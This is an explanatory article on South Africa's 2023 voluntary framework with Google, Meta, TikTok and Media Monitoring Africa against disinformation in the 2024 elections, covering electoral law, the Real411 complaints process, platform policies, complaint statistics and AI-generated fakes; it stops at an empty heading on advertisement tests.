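# South Africa's 2024 election disinformation framework with Google, Meta and TikTok

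## Election law, Real411 and the first agreements with platforms, 2019 to 2021

The 2023 framework was a voluntary agreement between South Africa's Electoral Commission, Google, Meta, TikTok and the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) to work together against false content around the national and provincial elections of 29 May 2024. They signed it on 3 July 2023, as Media Monitoring Africa (2023) announced the next day. The framework built on experience from the 2019 and 2021 elections. It also reflected the law, which gave the Electoral Commission a duty to protect elections but very little power over people who spread falsehoods about them.

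South Africa's Electoral Commission, still widely called the IEC after its older initials, is an independent constitutional body. Section 190 of the Constitution requires it to manage national, provincial and municipal elections, ensure that they are free and fair, and declare the results. Any further powers must come from statute.

### The law on false election statements

In the *Electoral Act, 1998*, the Parliament of South Africa made it an offence for anyone to publish false information with any one of three intentions:

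- to disrupt or prevent an election;
- to create hostility or fear, and by that means influence how an election runs or how it turns out;
- to influence the conduct or outcome of an election.

The provision, section 89(2) of the Act, requires a prosecutor to prove both the false publication and at least one of the intentions. The last intention is very broad, since nearly everything a campaigner publishes aims to influence the outcome, so in many cases the argument will be about whether the information was false. The subsection does not state whether the publisher must have known the information was false, although its heading is "Intentional false statements". A court may sentence an offender to a fine or up to ten years in prison. Parliament used the same words for local elections in section 69(2) of the Local Government: Municipal Electoral Act (2000).

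In 2015 the Constitutional Court of South Africa narrowed the offence in a case between two of the country's largest parties. The Democratic Alliance (DA) had sent voters a text message saying that an official report on spending at President Jacob Zuma's home showed "how Zuma stole your money". Zuma's party, the African National Congress, argued that this was false information within section 89(2). Five justices held that the section covers statements of fact, not opinion or comment, so they did not need to decide whether the message was false. They read the section narrowly because it limits freedom of expression and carries severe penalties. Two other justices called the message an election punchline and thought that only a readily falsifiable claim could fall within the section. On either view, much misleading political content falls outside the offence, including slanted interpretations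 of real events.

The Electoral Code of Conduct, a schedule to the same Act, binds a smaller group. Every party and candidate must subscribe to it before contesting an election. Item 9(1)(b) forbids them to publish false or defamatory allegations about a party, its candidates, its representatives or its members in connection with an election. The item does not mention intention to sway the vote, which makes it easier to breach than section 89(2), but it does not apply to ordinary social media users. Parties and candidates must also avoid language that provokes violence and take reasonable steps to stop their representatives and supporters from harassing journalists.

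Breaching the Code is a criminal offence. A court may also impose civil sanctions, such as a formal warning, a fine of up to R200,000, a ban on election advertising, a reduction in the party's votes, the disqualification of a candidate or the cancellation of the party's registration.

### Who may enforce it

Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) thinks these heavy penalties are poorly suited to online speech. *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024), its report to the IEC after the 2024 election, explains that someone must first lay a charge at a police station, the police then investigate, and a prosecutor decides whether to take the matter further before the question of a court hearing arises. A false post about where to vote can do harm in an afternoon, before this process is complete. MMA also called criminal law a blunt instrument. The state has to meet a high burden of proof, and criminal proceedings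 do not usually involve weighing constitutional rights such as freedom of expression against one another. Because criminal penalties severely restrict speech, MMA would reserve them for the most egregious cases.

MMA has an interest in this argument because it runs the alternative, but the IEC's record supports the argument. In the litigation over its powers, the IEC told the courts that it had referred only one matter under section 89 and the Code to the Electoral Court, the specialist court for election disputes. That referral was during the 2016 municipal elections. Otherwise, the IEC preferred to raise complaints in its party liaison committees and encourage conciliation.

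That litigation began in March 2019 with a complaint from the Good Party, led by Patricia de Lille, a former mayor of Cape Town who had left the DA. The DA had given its call-centre canvassers a script for telling voters that the party had "fired" De Lille over wrongdoing in the city. De Lille said she had resigned. On 15 April, about three weeks before the vote, the IEC found that the DA had breached item 9(1)(b), but left section 89(2) to the courts. It told the party to stop repeating the claim and to apologise publicly within three days. The DA went to the Electoral Court, which set the decision aside, and the IEC appealed.

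The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa dismissed the appeal on 23 July 2021, in *Electoral Commission of South Africa v Democratic Alliance and Others*. The court held that the IEC has statutory power to adjudicate only disputes "of an administrative nature" about the running of elections, which do not include disputes over what one party says about another party's leader. When someone complains of a breach of the Code, the IEC may try to conciliate, and its chief electoral officer may bring civil proceedings. The court thought that the IEC could also lay criminal charges. But the IEC may not find that a party has breached the Code or impose a sanction. The court reasoned in part that a breach is a crime, so a power to declare one would in effect let the IEC pronounce people guilty of an offence.

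The IEC had objected that this would leave it "toothless". The court disagreed and pointed to the civil route, which is much faster than a prosecution. The respondent has three days to answer an application, the applicant has two more to reply, and the court then hears the matter urgently. The court's answer is reasonable when the culprit is a party or a candidate, but the civil route is less useful against an anonymous account, because an applicant needs someone to take to court.

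The judges also thought the IEC had got its facts wrong. De Lille had resigned under threat of disciplinary charges, and in their view the DA had forced her out, so "fired" was not false. The disagreement suggests that an election authority could make mistakes if it had to rule quickly on the truth of campaign claims.

The Electoral Court had read item 9(1)(b) as applying only to falsehoods that affect the mechanics of an election. The appeal judges found that the Constitutional Court had never decided this, and they declined to interpret the item themselves. Their judgment is also unclear about which courts may rule on a breach. One passage reserves the question for criminal courts, while others describe magistrates' courts, high courts and the Electoral Court dealing with complaints under the Code.

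### Real411 and PADRE in the 2019 election

While the De Lille complaint was still before it, the IEC launched Real411 with MMA on 1 April 2019, five weeks before the national and provincial elections of 8 May. Anyone could use the website to report suspected disinformation on social media and follow the progress of the complaint. The name comes from "411", slang for information. Media Monitoring Africa (2019) called the process a world first.

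The Electoral Commission of South Africa (IEC) explained how Real411 would work in *Electoral Commission launches online reporting platform for digital disinformation*. A panel with expertise in media law and in social and digital media would consider each complaint and recommend action to the IEC. The IEC could then refer the matter for criminal or civil action, ask a platform to remove the material, or issue a public correction. The IEC placed Real411 within its Directorate of Electoral Offences, a panel of outside attorneys that it had first set up for the 2016 municipal elections to investigate alleged breaches of the Code. Complaints about anything other than social media still went to the Directorate or the Electoral Court.

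All of those options were requests, referrals or statements. None depended on a power to punish, so the 2021 judgment left the basic idea intact. However, Media Monitoring Africa later gave the judgment as one reason it dealt less directly with the IEC during the 2024 election than it had before.

For Real411, the IEC defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed to cause harm. In an election, that includes false information intended to "unduly affect participation in and the outcome of elections". Misinformation is false information spread without such intent, as when a voter shares the wrong address for a voting station in good faith. MMA's own definition of disinformation used the term "public harm", and its examples of harm closely followed the intentions in section 89(2). The working definition was still broader than the statute because it covered misleading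 information, which is not always false.

The partners also drafted a supplementary code on digital disinformation, which was voluntary for 2019. The IEC said it intended to formalise the code for later elections, depending on how the site performed. The code was still a draft in July 2020, according to *Code of Conduct* (2022), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of civic technology. The IEC introduced a binding version more than seven years after the launch, when it published *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026).

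To help people identify fake party adverts, the IEC asked parties in 2019 to upload their official advertising to an online repository, where anyone could check whether a poster or digital banner was genuine or had been altered. By 2021 the IEC and MMA were using a system called PADRE for this purpose. Such a repository depends on the parties' cooperation, since a missing advert may be a forgery or may be one the party never uploaded. Bird and Smith (2024) wrote in May 2024 that MMA had itself spent several months archiving the parties' online adverts from Meta's and Google's services.

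A few days before the 2019 vote, the Electoral Commission of South Africa (IEC) reported in *Electoral Commission on digital disinformation initiative* that Real411 had received more than 70 complaints. The panel had finalised 34 of them and found no deliberate disinformation. Several people had reported news articles or opinion pieces, and the IEC pointed out that a journalist who reports what a politician says is not spreading disinformation. It referred some of those complainants to the Press Council. Other users had mistaken satire for genuine content, particularly where it reused a party's own images. Some complaints concerned party messages that were offensive or inflammatory but not disinformation, and the IEC took these up with the parties.

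The update shows that many members of the public understood "disinformation" differently from the panel. More than half of the complaints were still open at that point, so the update is not evidence that the 2019 campaign was free of disinformation. Media Monitoring Africa later reported that Real411 received 99 complaints in the 2019 election period.

### The October 2021 agreement with the platforms

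In 2019 the platforms had no agreed part in the process. Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter ran their own initiatives on false news, for which the IEC thanked them. A referral from Real411 to a platform was only a request. On 19 October 2021, thirteen days before the municipal elections of 1 November, the IEC announced in *Electoral Commission on multi-stakeholder partnership to combat disinformation in 2021 municipal elections* (2021) that it and MMA had reached an agreement with Google, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok.

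William Bird, MMA's director, said the IEC would notify the platform concerned when a Real411 review pointed to disinformation or misinformation. The platform would acknowledge the notice and process it "as expeditiously as possible". Each company had appointed a person or a team to prioritise the IEC's referrals during the election period. Following its own policies, the company could remove the post, attach a warning or delist it. The companies had also offered political parties and others training in recognising disinformation.

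The platforms' own rules could cover more than the criminal law. Section 89(2) requires an intention to affect the election, whereas TikTok said it barred harmful misinformation "regardless of intent". But the companies kept the final decision, and the announcement set no deadline for making it.

The 2021 plan also included PADRE, software that the IEC said would "identify and eliminate" false information in advertisements across all media. Bird described it more modestly, as a transparent repository where people could verify that an advert was authentic and see adverts aimed at particular individuals or groups. Twitter and TikTok said they did not accept paid political advertising, so among the four companies the online side of the repository mattered mainly for Google and Facebook.

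Media Monitoring Africa counted 50 complaints to Real411 in the 2021 election period, about half the 2019 figure, and did not explain the fall. The 2021 vote was a local one, and the partners announced the new arrangement less than two weeks before it. These facts may help explain the fall, but they do not establish its cause. The counts measure how many reports people made to one website, and are a poor guide to how much false content was circulating.

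The status of the 2021 agreement is a little unclear. In its statement announcing the 2023 framework, which the Press Council republished as *Electoral Commission partners with social media giants to combat disinformation*, the IEC said it had worked with platforms before but that this was the first time anyone had signed a framework of cooperation. Yet in October 2021 its vice-chairperson, Janet Love, had already spoken of "the framework" and called the agreement ground-breaking.

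Facebook's head of public policy for Southern Africa, Nomonde Gongxeka-Seopa, said in the 2021 announcement that the company was looking forward to "receiving the final framework from the IEC", which probably explains the difference. The parties had therefore agreed to cooperate before the text was finished, and the announcement did not mention any signatures. It is not clear whether the IEC ever completed the text. In 2023 the partners had a signed document almost eleven months before the vote, and it provided for a working group to monitor how they carried it out. Twitter, now X, had joined the 2021 agreement but did not sign the new one.

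## The July 2023 framework and how a complaint was handled

The title of the five partners' agreement begins with the word "voluntary". The framework was not legally binding and set no penalty for a partner that did too little. Clause 1.1, which Media Monitoring Africa quotes in its report to the IEC, says the purpose was to identify "the measures that the Participants may put in place" against disinformation before and during the election period. The partners also wanted to promote conditions for a free, fair and credible election, and to help the IEC deal with intentionally false statements under section 89(2).

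### Promises and permissions

The IEC summarised the framework's terms in the statement that the Press Council republished. Under the firmest terms, the partners would cooperate in good faith during the election period, support a working group, promote access to accurate information, run awareness campaigns, and train parties and candidates to deal with disinformation. Media Monitoring Africa, which was to sit on the working group, said the group would monitor and report on the framework's implementation. Neither organisation said who would receive the reports or whether they would be public.

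The terms on harmful content were weaker. The IEC said the framework "allows" platforms to apply policies such as removing content, attaching advisory warnings and delisting posts. It also "enables" the signatories to cooperate with Real411 and with PADRE, the repository of political adverts. The companies could already do all of this without an agreement. A company that acted in good faith but removed nothing would not obviously have broken the framework.

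The IEC also said the platforms would add resources to prioritise its referrals, and William Bird of MMA said the platforms were "expected to acknowledge and swiftly process" each one. As in 2021, the IEC announced no deadline. In *How Meta Is Preparing for the 2024 South African Elections* (2024), Balkissa Idé Siddo, Meta's public policy director for Sub-Saharan Africa, described the framework as an agreement to collaborate "where possible".

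The framework did not require the companies to share confidential user data. This protected users' privacy, but it meant the IEC could not rely on the framework to find out who ran an anonymous account.

Dass, Hendricks and Robertson, lawyers at the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public-interest law organisation, read the terms a little more strongly. In *Framework Agreement between Big Tech Corporations, Electoral Bodies, and Media Monitoring Corporations*, they list the removal of false, manipulative or hateful content among the things the framework "encourages". They still conclude that a company faced no clear consequences for failing to meet its responsibilities, and they want punitive measures in any future version. But the companies could refuse to sign a tougher document. Bird said in BusinessLIVE's *Welcome to South Africa’s first AI election* (2024) that it was unusual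 to get them all to agree even to this one.

The same article introduced the framework as a response to AI-generated audio, images and video. However, AI-generated content does not appear in the IEC's summary of the terms, MMA's announcement or the list by Dass and colleagues. A fake video could still count as disinformation, because the IEC's definition depends on whether information is false or misleading and on the intention behind it, regardless of how it was made. The detailed AI rules that applied in 2024, such as those on labelling, came from the companies' own policies.

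### From a complaint to a published decision

During the 2024 election, a rumour circulated that the IEC's pens contained disappearing ink so that officials could mark the ballots again later. Someone who saw a TikTok video making this claim a week before the vote could report it free of charge on the Real411 website, without learning how TikTok's own reporting system worked, and then track the complaint.

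The complaint first has to be within scope. During an election period, this means that the content must be online, it must relate to the election, and there must be a reasonable basis for thinking that it meets the elements of at least one of four harms. Real411 borrowed these elements from existing South African law, as Media Monitoring Africa explains:

| Harm | What reviewers look for | Main legal source |
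|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | False information, published with intent to disrupt or influence an election | Electoral Act, section 89(2) |
| Hate speech | Words based on a prohibited ground, such as race, that could reasonably be read as intended to harm or incite harm; genuine art, academic inquiry and fair reporting are exempt | Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act |
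| Incitement | Words or conduct likely to lead to public violence, whether or not violence follows | Constitution, section 16(2); Riotous Assemblies Act |
| Harassment of journalists | Publication that the author knows, or ought to know, will cause harm or a reasonable fear of it | Protection from Harassment Act |

Three reviewers then assess the video separately. MMA says they bring media, technical and legal expertise. Bird and Thandi Smith, who headed MMA's policy programme, said in Daily Maverick's *Real411 is ready to process your complaints about election misinformation and disinformation* (2024) that more than 30 people reviewed complaints without pay and chose which ones to take. The reviewers included academics, lawyers and IT specialists. For 2024, MMA and the Mandela Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand gave them a one-day masterclass, and they also had small-group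 training on the system. Because MMA did not assign the complaints, it could not pick a friendly panel. But it is not clear how letting reviewers choose would ensure that the three people assessing each complaint had all three kinds of expertise between them.

The reviewers could establish fairly easily that the claim about the pens was false, but it is harder to tell from a short video what the person who posted it intended. MMA says it has "nuanced" the legal elements for use on the site, and it reports its findings on misinformation and disinformation together. An upheld complaint in that combined category therefore does not necessarily mean the reviewers found that someone lied on purpose or committed a crime.

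Reviewers must also consider a public-interest override. Even if a post meets all the elements of a harm, they can decide there is a good reason for it to stay in the public domain. MMA added this step so that the process would not put too much weight on restricting content at the expense of freedom of expression.

The file then goes to the secretariat, the staff within MMA who run Real411. A senior member, a qualified lawyer, reads the three reviews, analyses the complaint afresh and makes the final decision. Real411 publishes the outcome with reasons and any proposed remedy, and tells the complainant directly. The secretariat may also produce an infographic to help people share the correct information.

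Accounts of the IEC's part in the decision differ. In July 2023 the IEC described much the same arrangement as in 2019, in which a panel of experts made recommendations and the IEC decided what to do. Bird and Smith wrote in May 2024 that the IEC reviewed each election complaint internally and that the secretariat decided the outcome after receiving the IEC's input. MMA's report after the vote said that the IEC had used its access to complaints mostly to stay informed, while the reviewers and secretariat settled the outcomes. MMA's account is probably the best guide to what happened in practice. It attributed the IEC's smaller role to pressure of work as well as the 2021 appeal judgment. When the IEC launched its national results centre, it had at least 17 matters before the Electoral Court or the Constitutional Court.

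### Where the platform takes over

If the secretariat upholds the complaint, it may send the video to TikTok and ask the company to remove it or take other action. Meta created a "trusted flagger" profile for such requests, which gave MMA and the IEC a dedicated channel to its reviewers.

At this point the company judges the post under its own rules, and Real411's finding does not bind it. Bird told BusinessLIVE, "They have all the power." The IEC's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, could speak only of "expectations". *S. Africa fights disinformation with tech giants* (Mlilo, 2024) reported that he expected the platforms to remove false content or at least warn the public about it.

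The process also becomes much less transparent once a complaint reaches a platform. After the election, Media Monitoring Africa wrote that it had little information about what the platforms did with the complaints it escalated or how long they took. The person who reported the pen video could read Real411's reasons for upholding the complaint, but might never learn why TikTok had left the video up.

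Anyone unhappy with Real411's finding can ask for a second review or appeal to a panel chaired by Zak Yacoob, a retired justice of the Constitutional Court. The appeal concerns only Real411's finding. If an appeal succeeded, the framework would not oblige a platform to restore a post it had already deleted.

### What each company set up

In April 2024 all three companies published their plans for the election. Meta said it would open an Elections Operations Center for South Africa, where staff from its intelligence, engineering, legal and other teams would look for threats in real time. Dass and colleagues later wrote that Meta had launched it. Idé Siddo explained that Meta removed only the most serious misinformation from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, such as posts that could contribute to imminent violence or that aimed to suppress voting. For other false content, Meta relied on two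 fact-checking partners, Africa Check and the news agency AFP, which could work in English and several local languages, including Afrikaans, Zulu, Sotho and Setswana. When they debunked a post, Meta would add a warning label and show it to fewer people. A successful complaint to Real411 might therefore lead to a label rather than removal.

Meta also worked with Africa Check to train IEC staff in detecting misinformation, and with the IEC and MMA to train more than 160 government communicators. Idé Siddo did not list WhatsApp among the services from which Meta removed misinformation. On WhatsApp, Meta supported chat services that taught digital skills. WhatsApp is difficult for any complaints system because it is encrypted and only a group's members can see what is shared there.

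TikTok (2024) opened an Election Centre inside its app with information from the IEC and others in English, Afrikaans, isiZulu, Sesotho and Setswana. Labels on election videos linked to the centre. A specialist team worked from what TikTok called "Mission Control", and the non-profit Code for Africa checked facts in many South African languages. The company continued to refuse paid political advertising. If a politician's or party's account posted misinformation that could undermine the election, TikTok might stop the account from posting for up to 30 days.

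TikTok's figures on its own enforcement are less informative than they look. The company said that 99% of the election and civic misinformation it removed in the last quarter of 2023 came down before anyone reported it. This figure leaves out any misinformation that TikTok failed to find. A TikTok director also told Mlilo that the company had removed more than 721,000 videos from South Africa, but that count included hate speech and criminal content.

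Google concentrated on advertising and search. According to *How Google is Supporting Election Integrity in South Africa* (Ndichu, 2024), election advertisers had to verify their identity and show who had paid for each advert. They could target people only by age, gender and general location. Google published the adverts and advertisers' spending in a searchable report. It also funded a fact-checking coalition led by Africa Check and worked with the IEC to train party representatives, including on how to report harmful content.

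TikTok and YouTube both required creators to label realistic AI-generated content. TikTok banned AI-generated content that showed a public figure endorsing a political view, and YouTube banned manipulated content that misled people and could cause serious harm. Google required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that depicted real or realistic-looking people or events. It also limited which election questions its Gemini chatbot and AI search tool would answer, and its SynthID tool could embed a hidden watermark in AI-generated images and audio. Meta let fact-checkers rate AI-generated posts in the same way as other posts.

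Many of these rules depended on people being honest about what they had made. Someone who creates a fake speech to deceive voters has little reason to label it, and a watermark helps only if the tool that produced the fake added one. The companies still had to detect deliberate fakes themselves or wait for a user, a fact-checker or Real411 to report them.

The Legal Resources Centre's *Analysis of the election plans against international best practices* compared the three companies' plans with guidelines from the European Commission and the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a non-profit that assists election authorities. It found that Google mostly relied on existing policies and adopted very few measures specifically for this election. Under the European guidelines, very large platforms should review their measures after an election and publish a version of the review. None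 of the companies promised to do this for South Africa in its April announcement.

### X declines to join

X was invited to join the framework but did not take part, according to Media Monitoring Africa (MMA). Real411 still accepted complaints about posts on X, since it covers content on any platform, but X had made no commitment to prioritise them. MMA was particularly concerned because X appeared to have no policies or standards on misinformation and disinformation. Without them, a request that X enforce its own rules would have little basis.

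The explanations for X's absence come from its critics. Dass and colleagues think X probably stayed out because its owner, Elon Musk, strongly advocates limited censorship. They infer this from his general views and do not cite any statement by X about the framework. Bird told Wired that Musk had "completely trashed the whole thing" after taking over, and that X "didn't want to engage" in discussions about election guidelines for the whole African continent (Elliott, 2024). Those talks were separate from the South African framework, but X's absence from both suggests that its objection was not to the terms of one agreement.

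### The free-speech objection

Others have objected to the idea of Real411. A year after the site's launch, the columnist Michael Morris called its "digital offences" an ill-defined category of crime. His column's title, *Who decides what is true or not?* (Morris, 2020), is a fair question about any such arrangement. In the De Lille case, an election authority and a court had disagreed about whether a single word was false. Volunteers working quickly in the last week of a campaign will also make mistakes.

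The framework is voluntary, which makes part of this problem worse. A court can test a law that restricts speech against the Constitution, but it is much less clear what the author of a post can challenge when a company deletes it under its own rules, after a request from a non-profit that works with a state body. The IEC also had an interest in some of the complaints. Daily Maverick carried Bird and Smith's warning about false content attacking the IEC and its vice-chairperson, Janet Love, and such content is not always easy to distinguish from harsh but legitimate criticism of an election authority.

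MMA's reply relies mainly on how the process is designed. Reviewers apply published criteria drawn from South African law, so the harms were better defined by 2024 than Morris's description suggests. The public-interest override protects some content that meets those criteria, and outsiders can check the published reasons. Real411 cannot punish anyone or delete anything. Bird and Smith also wrote that donors had no influence over complaints. After more than 3,000 reviews, they acknowledged some errors but said they had no reason to suspect bias for or against any party or donor.

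That last assessment is MMA's view of its own work, and its claim to independence is not entirely consistent. Bird and Smith wrote that neither MMA nor the IEC could influence the outcome of a complaint, but they also wrote that the secretariat, which is part of MMA, decided the outcome after hearing from the IEC. MMA describes informing the complainant directly but does not mention any notice to the person who wrote the post, so that person may have a right to appeal a finding they don't know about.

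Dass and colleagues support action against disinformation but want platforms to explain removals clearly to users, with an independent body monitoring them and a system of appeals. Real411 meets some of these demands for its own findings by giving reasons and allowing appeals. However, this process does not cover the company's decision to remove a post, which matters most to the person who posted it.

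## The 2024 campaign, its AI fakes and the platforms' response

Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) reported to the IEC twice on Real411's work in the 2024 election. In its interim report of 31 May, two days after the vote, MMA put the number of complaints at about 200. Its final report in July gives three totals in different places: "over 285", 286 and 289. MMA did not explain this small discrepancy. The best figure to use is probably 286, because it appears in both a chart and the text.

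### How much the complaints grew

In June 2024 William Bird of MMA said that complaints had increased roughly six-fold, according to allAfrica's *Lies, Damned Lies and Dodgy Data*. That is about right compared with the 2021 local elections, when Real411 received 50 complaints, since 286 is 5.7 times as many. But 286 is only 2.9 times the 99 complaints of 2019, which is a fairer comparison because that was also a national election.

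MMA suggested several reasons for the rise. More people may have known about Real411, parties and voters may have used social media more, and a turbulent campaign may have left people less sure what to believe. It called these explanations anecdotal.

Orange Farm News, a local outlet, reported in June 2024 that Thandi Smith of MMA had given a conference panel a much larger figure of more than 1,000 complaints, over 300 of them flagged as misinformation or disinformation. MMA did not repeat the figure of 1,000 in its final report. Smith may have been counting all submissions, including those unrelated to the election. The same article mentions a six-fold increase, which fits the smaller total, while 1,000 complaints would have been 20 times the 2021 figure.

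It is also unclear what share of complaints reviewers upheld. In July MMA said they had upheld 53% of the misinformation and disinformation complaints they had finished reviewing. The interim report's chart appears to reverse these figures, with 47% upheld and 53% dismissed. Both could be correct if reviewers upheld about two-thirds of the complaints they completed after 31 May, but MMA did not mention such a jump, so one of the charts may be mislabelled. Either way, reviewers dismissed about half of these complaints.

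The share of reports that were upheld had risen from around 41% in 2021, which MMA saw as a sign that the public was getting better at recognising falsehoods or that there were more of them. However, the 2021 figure came from monitoring during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were probably reporting a different mix of claims.

### Which platforms people complained about

MMA published two breakdowns by platform, one for all complaints and one for disinformation:

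| Service | Owner signed the 2023 framework | All complaints | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | 63% | 68% |
| TikTok | Yes | 11% | 15% |
| WhatsApp | Yes (Meta) | 10% | 8% |
| Facebook | Yes (Meta) | 6% | 6% |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 3% | 0% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | 2% | 1% |
| Other websites | No | 4% | 1% |

These percentages are identical in the interim and final reports, although the total grew by more than 40% in between. All fourteen figures are very unlikely to have stayed the same by chance, so MMA probably reused its May charts, in which case the table describes roughly the first 200 complaints. It is also unclear what the last column counts. In May MMA described it as content "found to be disinformation", but in July it labelled the same figures as complaints about misinformation and disinformation, which would include complaints that reviewers dismissed.

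With those caveats, the table gives a rough idea of how much of the problem the framework could reach. TikTok's 15%, WhatsApp's 8%, Facebook's 6% and YouTube's 1% add up to 30%. For most of the rest, Real411 could only write to X, which had made no commitment to respond. The 30% overstates the framework's reach a little because it includes WhatsApp's encrypted groups, and without WhatsApp it falls to 22%. Even if all 286 complaints had concerned disinformation, 30% would be only about 86.

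Like the totals, these percentages reflect who chose to complain and do not measure how common disinformation was on each service. Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, describe X as the place where politicians, journalists and commentators gather, despite its smaller user base. They are probably more likely than most people to know about a complaints website. WhatsApp, which 96% of South Africans use, accounted for only 8% of the disinformation complaints.

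A complaint about a post with ten views also counts the same as a complaint about one with a million. MMA itself thought TikTok and WhatsApp might have notably more harmful content than people had reported, partly because video is hard to analyse.

### What the false claims were about

MMA sorted the content into four broad groups: claims about how voting works, about parties and candidates, about the results, and about the IEC and its commissioners.

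Claims about voting increased sharply in the last week of the campaign. The election had several new arrangements that voters could misunderstand, including independent candidates and a third ballot paper. Some rumours were fairly harmless, such as the claim that people with false nails could not vote. MMA was more worried about false information on how ballot boxes were stored and transported and on changes to voting stations.

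One of the most persistent rumours was that if a person did not vote, officials would count it as a vote for the governing African National Congress (ANC). *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*, a case study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found identical claims going back to at least 2011. The IEC had denied the rumour in 2019, explaining that it counts only valid votes cast. In 2024 a TikTok video by Daily Maverick correcting the claim drew nearly 150,000 views. But when Africa Check posted its own correction, a user asked how anyone could know that Africa Check was genuine.

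False claims about parties either exaggerated a party's own performance or discredited its rivals. For example, Facebook users shared a real photograph of an open-air toilet and falsely blamed the ANC for installing it. Africa Check found that a council run by the Democratic Alliance had installed it.

False results appeared during both voting and the count. MMA was particularly concerned because some came from the official social media accounts of parties or their representatives. It gave the example of KwaZulu-Natal, where it saw a high risk of conflict after the election, but did not name the accounts. Supporters who believe their party has already won may well conclude that a different official result is fraudulent.

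Many of the attacks on the IEC targeted its vice-chairperson, Janet Love. In January 2024 Love had said that former president Jacob Zuma's criminal record would prevent him from standing. Zuma's new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party accused her of bias towards the ANC and demanded that she resign, Mokgobu reported in *MK’s call for Janet Love's resignation ‘lacks substance’*. The IEC called the demand baseless. In a statement that The Citizen published, the party also alleged that Love was acting under President Cyril Ramaphosa's influence to skew the election. Real411 received reports of posts that called for Love's arrest or insinuated that she was rigging the vote.

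People could reasonably debate whether an election commissioner should have commented in January on Zuma's eligibility. But the allegation of rigging was a factual claim, and MMA found that people attacking the IEC and its commissioners had offered no credible basis for their claims.

The MK Party had also cast doubt on the count before it started. Van Damme and colleagues describe how party members stormed IEC storage facilities on 26 May and posted pictures of ballot boxes, suggesting that someone was stealing votes. They compare this with the "Big Lie" campaigns against election results in the United States and Brazil. They also think Russian help was likely, but admit they have only circumstantial evidence.

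Claims that the election was rigged continued after the vote. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the IEC was still objecting to "sustained, yet inaccurate, statements" about the 2024 results in May 2026, after Julius Malema, leader of the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), alleged vote rigging on a podcast.

Real411 was less suited to organised influence campaigns. According to Van Damme and colleagues, political players hired "mega influencers" to promote one party or attack another, and some changed sides between campaigns. A paid post can mislead readers about who is behind it without containing a false statement. Real411's reviewers assess individual complaints, although MMA says they consider the surrounding context. MMA also found that supporters, rather than well-known politicians, usually shared the worst posts, which made it harder to hold a party responsible.

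### The AI fakes

The best-known fake of the campaign was an AI-generated TikTok video of Donald Trump, then a former US president, urging South Africans to vote for the MK Party. Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, Jacob Zuma's daughter and later an MK member of parliament, shared it on X, where it received more than 150,000 views. DFRLab thinks she probably knew it was fake, because she added several laughing emojis.

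Two other X users replied with their own fake Trump clips, made with a free voice tool. In one, the fake Trump told viewers to ignore the "stupid party" and vote for the Inkatha Freedom Party. In the other, he recommended the EFF.

X had stayed out of the framework, but it attached a "manipulated media" label to Zuma-Sambudla's post, so it evidently had some means of dealing with AI fakes. The video still reached a large audience, although it is unclear how many people watched it before X added the label.

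Another fake showed then-US President Joe Biden threatening to impose sanctions on South Africa and declare it an enemy state if the ANC won. This video also appeared first on TikTok. It later disappeared from there, but copies turned up on Facebook and X, and someone sent one to Africa Check's tip line for suspicious WhatsApp messages. DFRLab does not say whether TikTok or the uploader deleted the original.

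A third video, in which the rapper Eminem appeared to insult the ANC over an animated EFF flag, followed a similar route. When it was no longer on TikTok, an account called Flipside Radar posted it on Instagram as "humour". Instagram added a "False information" label with a link to Africa Check's article. Meta had said its fact-checking system would work this way, but it is unclear from the label alone whether Instagram also showed the video to fewer people.

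Some AI images were harder to classify. In May a Facebook user posted a picture of a potholed road with Cape Town's Table Mountain in the background, implying that the Western Cape was poorly governed. AFP traced it to an artist who had labelled it as AI art two weeks earlier. The Referendum Party, which campaigned in the same province, posted two AI images of a ruined and a prosperous Cape Town to illustrate the choice before voters, though few people would have mistaken these for photographs.

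DFRLab concluded that AI-generated disinformation was very rare compared with the ordinary kind, and found no evidence that the AI-generated material had affected the results. Van Damme and colleagues also found few examples, and quoted Africa Check as saying there had been far fewer than anticipated. They suggest that public awareness may have discouraged people from using AI fakes, but their survey evidence for this is weak. In the survey, 77% of South Africans agreed that AI makes it easier to produce realistic fake news, against a global average of 74%.

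These studies rely heavily on content that researchers and fact-checkers could see. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) examined 22,384 messages from 47 politically active WhatsApp groups and identified AI deepfakes as one factor that helped false narratives spread there. This does not necessarily contradict DFRLab, because deepfakes could have mattered in some private groups and still have been rare overall. But it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the public examples.

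The finding that AI fakes played a limited role applies only to 2024. Van Damme and colleagues called their paper a "snapshot in time". Ahead of the November 2026 local elections, TechCentral predicted that any party operative would be able to fake an opponent's voice for the price of a burger.

### What the platforms did when MMA alerted them

Bird gave a fairly positive account of the signatories just after the vote, saying that other platforms, including Meta and TikTok, had acted when alerted to disinformation, while "X has done nothing" (Hussain, News24, 4 June 2024). But MMA admitted in its July report that it knew little about how the platforms had handled its referrals.

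The two statements are compatible if MMA saw some posts disappear or heard informally that a company had acted, but never received a full record. Bird's remark is still weak evidence, because MMA did not publish how many complaints it escalated, how many led to a removal or a label, or how long each company took. Without these figures, "took action" could mean that TikTok and Meta dealt with nearly every referral within hours, or with a few of them after several days.

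There is even less evidence about Google's response. The Legal Resources Centre found very few complaints about Google's services on Real411 between April and June 2024, so the complaints process hardly tested the company. The Centre also found no information on PADRE about adverts on any Google service, although Google's own advertising report covered them.

Dass and colleagues, who work at the Centre, concluded that the companies "ultimately failed to fully uphold their commitments". They included Meta in this criticism, but their test before the 2024 vote covered only YouTube and TikTok, and their evidence on Meta comes from two tests in 2023.

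### The advertisement tests

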